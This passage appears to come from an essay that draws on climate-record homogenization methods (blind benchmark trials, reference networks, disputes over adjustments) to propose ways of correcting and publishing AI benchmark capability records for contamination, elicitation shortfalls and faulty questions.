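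The later MULTITEST project automated the process so that it could repeat each test 100 times. Guijarro, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation* that in one of the more realistic tests, the typical error of a monthly temperature was 0.82 °C before correction. The best program, ACMANT, reduced it to 0.28 °C, and the pairwise algorithm reduced it to 0.45 °C. A program that examined each station without its neighbours increased it to 1.11 °C. Two of the project's researchers had written the two programs that did best overall, ACMANT and Climatol, though every program received the same data.

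MULTITEST also tested breaks that shift many stations in the same direction within a decade. With four stations out of ten affected, most methods still worked. With seven out of ten, the pairwise methods did clearly better than most of the others. In a larger test, 36 of 40 stations shifted upward around 1975, and every method treated the shift as a change in climate, even though the other four stations were unaffected. Four clean private benchmarks among 40 would likewise be too few for these methods to detect an error shared by the other 36.

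### Why corrections fall short when errors share a sign

Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, tested how well the pairwise algorithm recovers a national temperature trend. Peter Thorne built eight artificial US temperature records from climate simulations, with the same stations and gaps as the real network. Claude Williams and Matthew Menne, who had developed the algorithm, ran it without knowing which errors he had inserted. They used the standard version and 100 others with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of neighbours and the threshold for accepting a break.

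| Artificial record | Inserted breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect data | None | National trend unchanged |
| Large breaks | About five per station, in no preferred direction | Trends close to the truth, with errors either way |
| Clustered breaks (four records) | Many in one direction, including a shift at 70% of stations within seven years | Every version moved the trend closer to the truth, the best ones by more than 95% of the error |
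| Many small breaks | About ten per station, most of them leaning one way | Every version moved the trend in the right direction, but not far enough |

An example with one station reproduces the shortfall in the last row. Suppose the station has ten breaks that all push the readings upward, six of 0.1 °C and four of 0.4 °C, for a total of 2.2 °C. A method that finds only breaks larger than 0.3 °C removes 1.6 °C and leaves 0.6 °C, all of it upward. If three of the small breaks had pushed downward instead, the six small breaks would have cancelled out and the method would have left no net error. Counting detected breaks is also a poor way to score a method, because here finding four of the ten breaks removes 73% of the error.

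Undetected breaks also make the other corrections too small. If a station jumps by 0.4 °C and its neighbour has an undetected jump of 0.1 °C at about the same time, the difference between them changes by only 0.3 °C, so the correction is 0.1 °C too small. These mistakes tend to average out across neighbours when the undetected breaks point in random directions, but not when they share a direction.

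When errors all push a record in the same direction, requiring strong evidence for each correction keeps the result closer to the uncorrected trend. Williams and colleagues tried 500 versions of the correction method on one record, and the only extreme outlier came from very cautious settings that left most of the error in place.

In the real data, corrected only for reading hours, American maximum temperatures rose by 0.18 °C per decade from 1979 to 2010. All 101 versions of the algorithm gave a higher figure, from 0.20 to 0.31 °C. Because the algorithm had tended to undercorrect in the trial, Williams and colleagues treated 0.18 °C as a lower limit and thought the official corrected trend was probably still too low.

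A corrected AI record would probably have the same problem. Large leaks are the easiest to find, while rewordings and small leaks may add 0.1 on the logit scale to dozens of benchmarks without anyone detecting them. If these small errors grow over time, the corrected trend will still be too steep. To estimate them, an analyst could choose ten benchmarks at random from those with no detected leak, write new versions, and measure the average inflation. Subtracting that average from the scores on every apparently clean benchmark would overcorrect some and undercorrect others, but it would remove most of the bias from the trend if the analyst repeated the estimate for models of different ages.

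### The reference network

Artificial records contain only the errors their makers thought of, so climate scientists also need a test on real data. NOAA began building the US Climate Reference Network in 2001, partly in response to criticism of the older stations. The network has 114 stations in the contiguous states, all in rural places away from direct urban influence. Each station has three calibrated thermometers that take a reading every two seconds.

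*Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2016) compared old stations with nearby reference stations from 2004 to 2015, using 651 pairs within 100 miles of each other. The official correction uses the reference stations as neighbours, which would have made the test circular, so the researchers reran the algorithm without them.

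The corrections brought the trends at the old stations much closer to those at the reference stations. Pairs of corrected stations also differed about as much as pairs of reference stations the same distance apart, so most of the remaining differences were probably real differences in local climate.

The test was less useful for the national trend. Upward and downward breaks balanced during those years, so the raw and corrected national averages were nearly the same, and the reference network couldn't show which was better. Corrected maximum temperatures also rose significantly more slowly than those at the reference stations. Hausfather and colleagues suspect the instruments are the cause, because most of the old stations lack the fans that draw air past the reference thermometers. If so, most old stations share the error, and comparing them with their neighbours can't remove it.

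Testing earlier corrections requires a different reference. Vose, Applequist and colleagues (2012) used six reanalyses in *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network*. Reanalyses reconstruct past weather by combining a forecasting model with many kinds of observations. From 1979 to 2008, a period that includes the switch to electronic thermometers, the corrected station records showed warming of 0.327 °C per decade, and the reanalyses showed an average of 0.342 °C per decade.

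AI evaluators could build a reference suite on the same principle. One organization would write private tasks, have several people check each answer key, and run every important new model under a fixed protocol. Analysts would use these scores only to test their corrections, not to make them. Running older open models on the suite would extend the scores back several years.

### Disputes over the adjustments

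Corrections roughly double the American warming trend over the past century, so critics suspect that scientists adjust the data until they see the warming they expect. The blind trials are good evidence against this, because when the inserted errors created false warming in Thorne's records with clustered breaks, the algorithm reduced the trend. The standard version of the algorithm also gives almost the same trend in real maximum temperatures whether or not scientists first correct for the time of day when thermometers were read, so that correction isn't producing the extra warming by itself.

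Some mistakes have also gone in the opposite direction from the supposed expectation. Skeptical Science describes adjustments to Arctic station data that hid part of the recent warming. Many stations far apart had received similar corrections within a short period, and real changes in measurement are unlikely to explain that.

A more serious criticism is that the corrections are unstable. NOAA reruns the pairwise algorithm on its global dataset almost every day, and Peter O'Neill downloaded 3,689 versions over ten years. *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* (O'Neill, Connolly and colleagues, 2022) compared the breaks in these versions with station histories from 24 countries. In the current version of the dataset, only 16% of the breaks appeared in more than three quarters of the runs, and 64% appeared in less than a quarter. Only 19% were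 within a year of a documented event. At Valentia Observatory in Ireland, parallel measurements had shown that a move in 2001 lowered the readings by 0.3 °C, but the algorithm missed the move in all five versions that some of the researchers had checked earlier.

The way they counted breaks makes the algorithm look less stable than it is. Suppose a station has two breaks that appear in every run and ten that each appear in 5% of runs. Then 2 of the 12 breaks (17%) are consistent, but those two make up 80% of the 2.5 breaks in an average run. They also counted a break as several breaks if its date varied slightly between runs. At Cheb in the Czech Republic, 77% of runs found a shift on one of three dates between November 2012 and August 2013. This was probably a single event, but none of the three dates counted as consistent.

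The low match with documents is harder to judge. At a station with three documented events in a century, a break placed at random would fall within a year of one of them about 6% of the time. A match of 19% is therefore probably better than chance, but the match in Ukraine was only 5% to 6%. Station histories are often incomplete, and some documented events don't affect the readings, so even a perfect algorithm wouldn't match the documents completely.

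Unstable corrections matter most to a regional trend if they lean in one direction, which O'Neill and colleagues didn't focus on. An earlier blog post, *Flutter in GHCN V3 adjusted temperatures* (2017), compared the corrections in two versions of the dataset. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.33 °C and averaged close to zero in every month of the year. Errors like these largely cancel in a global average, but the comparison can't rule out an error that both versions share.

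Comparisons between methods also show that the corrections are much more reliable for the direction of a regional change than for the history of a single station. The three programs that Lundstad and colleagues compared gave similar results even though one detected far more breaks than the others. According to Chan and colleagues, different methods all lower land temperatures from before the 1940s by several tenths of a degree, but the exact amount varies.

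This is less reassuring for AI. If errors in the individual corrections are independent, averaging over 10,000 stations makes the error in the average a hundred times smaller than a typical individual error, but averaging over 40 benchmarks makes it only about six times smaller. People also often care about a single model, as someone might care about the temperature at Valentia. An unstable correction could therefore noticeably change an AI record even if it would hardly affect a global temperature record.

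### An artificial trial for AI records

Researchers could test corrections to capability records in the same way, and it would cost little because they would simulate the scores instead of running models. The organizers would first create about 300 artificial models from six developers, released over five years. Each artificial record would have its own hidden trend. In some, capability would rise steadily, and in others it would speed up, level off, or jump as it might after a new training method. Without such jumps, a method that removed every sudden improvement would look better than it should.

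The organizers would then create 40 benchmarks of varying difficulty, with the newer ones generally harder. To calculate a score, they could use

score = (1 − *f*) × [*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)], where *p* = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*) − *d*).

Here *C* is capability, *D* is difficulty, *α* is the slope and σ is the S-shaped curve, all from the Rosetta Stone model. *d* is the shortfall from weak elicitation, *m* is the share of questions that the AI model can answer from memory, and *f* is the share of faulty questions on which every answer is marked wrong.

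For example, suppose a model could solve 70% of the questions, but a weak scaffold lowers its score by 0.2 on the logit scale, to 66%. If the model has also memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions, the score rises to 69%. If 5% of the questions are also faulty, it falls back to 66%. The participants would see only this last number, plus some noise. They would have to work out from other scores and documents that the score contained three errors, two of which nearly cancelled.

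Each error should change over time as it does in real records. Leaks, for instance, should begin only after a benchmark's release and affect some developers more than others. The organizers should also make some developers' models unusually good at certain subjects. They should then delete most of the scores, because real records have many gaps.

The amount of noise determines how hard the trial is. The typical scatter of 0.45 logits in Zhu's data comes partly from leaks and other errors. If the organizers added noise of 0.45 and then inserted more errors, the artificial scores would scatter more than real ones and the methods would look weaker than they are. The organizers should choose the noise so that the total scatter, including the inserted errors, matches the real data. Venema's team had a related problem and used only 15 of its 20 main networks in the analysis, because some of the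 real data it had imitated still contained breaks.

At least five kinds of record would be useful.

| Artificial record | What the organizers insert | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No errors, but one real jump in capability | Whether a method removes real progress |
| Mixed | Separate leaks, shortfalls and faulty questions | Accuracy under ordinary conditions |
| One-directional | Many small leaks that grow over time | How much a method undercorrects |
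| Shared | The same leak on every public benchmark at once | Whether the stated uncertainty covers an error that comparison can't find |
| Saturated | Newest models above 95% on most benchmarks | Whether the intervals widen at the end |

A hundred records of each kind would be enough for a first trial. If a method's error in the trend varies by 20 percentage points from record to record, we could estimate its average error to within about 4 points from a hundred records.

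The teams would also receive a change log with some entries missing and others describing changes that had no effect, like the false entries in Thorne's artificial station histories. One group would generate the data and hold the answers. Before the trial, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers so that everyone could later check that nobody had altered them. The teams would submit their corrected records, code and a 95% interval for each trend. As in Venema's trial, the organizers would separately report any submissions made after the answers were revealed.

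Scoring should give priority to the accuracy of the trend. Suppose true capability rises by 1.0 a year and the uncorrected record shows 1.4. Team A's corrected record shows 1.3, and its ranking of the models correlates at 0.99 with the true ranking. Team B's record shows 1.05, with a correlation of 0.97. Team A has removed a quarter of the trend error and team B has removed seven eighths, so B's record is better for forecasting even though A ranks the models better. The organizers should report both measures, because someone choosing between two models may care more about the ranking.

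They should also report whether each method's errors lean in one direction. A method whose trend is always 0.1 too high may have a smaller typical error than one that is sometimes 0.2 too high and sometimes 0.2 too low, but it will mislead everyone in the same way. The 95% intervals should contain the true trend in about 95 records out of 100. On records with a shared leak, the right answer would be a wide interval, because a team could not meet that standard with a narrow one.

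The results would still depend on how the organizers built the data. *Time Series Homogenization with ACMANT* (2023) found that errors in regional temperature trends were particularly sensitive to the properties of the artificial climate and to fine details of the correction method. At least two groups should therefore build records independently. A smaller trial with real models would also help, because it would test the corrections on actual memorization, which the formula above describes only crudely. Organizers could train copies of several open models with and without leaked questions, give the teams only the contaminated copies' scores, and use the clean copies' scores as the answers.

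### Rules for publishing a corrected record

A publisher should permanently keep the raw scores, the model's answers and the transcripts of its runs. Corrections rest on judgments that may turn out to be wrong, and later analysts can redo the corrections only if they have the original data. NOAA publishes both raw and corrected temperatures, but O'Neill could study how the corrections changed only because he had saved the daily files himself. The publisher should therefore archive every version of the record, and number and date each one.

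The publisher should also log every change in measurement and, where possible, run the old and new methods together before switching.

| Change | What to record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, and how many others the evaluator tried | Both prompts on the same models |
| Scaffold | Code version and available tools | Both scaffolds on old and new models |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and attempts | Scores at both limits |
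| Task version | Questions and answers added, removed or edited | Older models on both versions |
| Access | Model version, host, settings and date | An unchanged open model as a control |
| Scoring rule | Treatment of refusals, cheating and failed runs | Old transcripts scored under both rules |

The control takes few resources and catches changes that nobody thought to log. If an evaluator runs its own copy of the same open model every month and the score suddenly falls by more than noise can explain, something in the measurement must have changed.

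Corrected scores should appear in a separate file that lists each correction by cause, so that readers can undo any they disagree with. The publisher should set the rules for corrections before seeing the newest model's scores. Otherwise, an analyst who expects slow progress may look harder for leaks after a surprisingly high score than after a low one. Publishing the code also helps. NOAA's *Modifications to pairwise homogeneity adjustment software to improve run-time efficiency* (2012) describes programming errors in the pairwise algorithm that were found in 2011 during a project supervised by an outside foundation. NOAA then corrected them.

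Evaluators can do little about leaks without information from developers. For each benchmark, a developer should disclose how it searched the training data for the questions, how many it found, and how the model scored on those it found and those it didn't. It should also give the training data's end date. Currently, some developers don't give an end date, and all the evaluation documents that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato audited were incomplete.

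A publisher can use the sign of an error even when nobody can estimate its size. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 questions, which is 1.39 on the logit scale. The standard error is 0.11, so noise alone gives a 95% interval of 1.39 ± 0.22, or about 76% to 83%. Rewritten versions of similar benchmarks suggest that leaks added somewhere between 0 and 0.5 logits.

If the record measures performance under fixed conditions, the leak extends the interval only downward:

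lower limit = 1.39 − 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.67, or 66%

upper limit = 1.39 + 0.22 = 1.61, or 83%.

The interval runs from 14 points below the published score to 3 points above it. Widening it equally on both sides would wrongly suggest that a leak might have lowered the score. Subtracting the midpoint of 0.25 and keeping the original width would also be wrong, because nothing shows that the midpoint is more likely than the ends.

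If the target is the best elicited performance, weak prompting or too small a budget may also have kept the measured score below the true value. Without a limit on that shortfall, the publisher should report only "at least 66%". If tests with larger budgets and better scaffolds supported a limit of 0.4, the upper end would be 2.01, or 88%.

The same method gives an interval for progress. Suppose an older model scored 50% on the same benchmark when its questions were newer, and leaks added at most 0.1 to its score. The measured improvement is 1.39. It could be 0.5 too large if only the newer model benefited from leaks, or 0.1 too small if only the older one did. If the noise in the two scores is independent, it adds 0.28 on each side, so the true improvement is between 0.61 and 1.77. The newer model is clearly better, but its improvement could be less than half the measured value.
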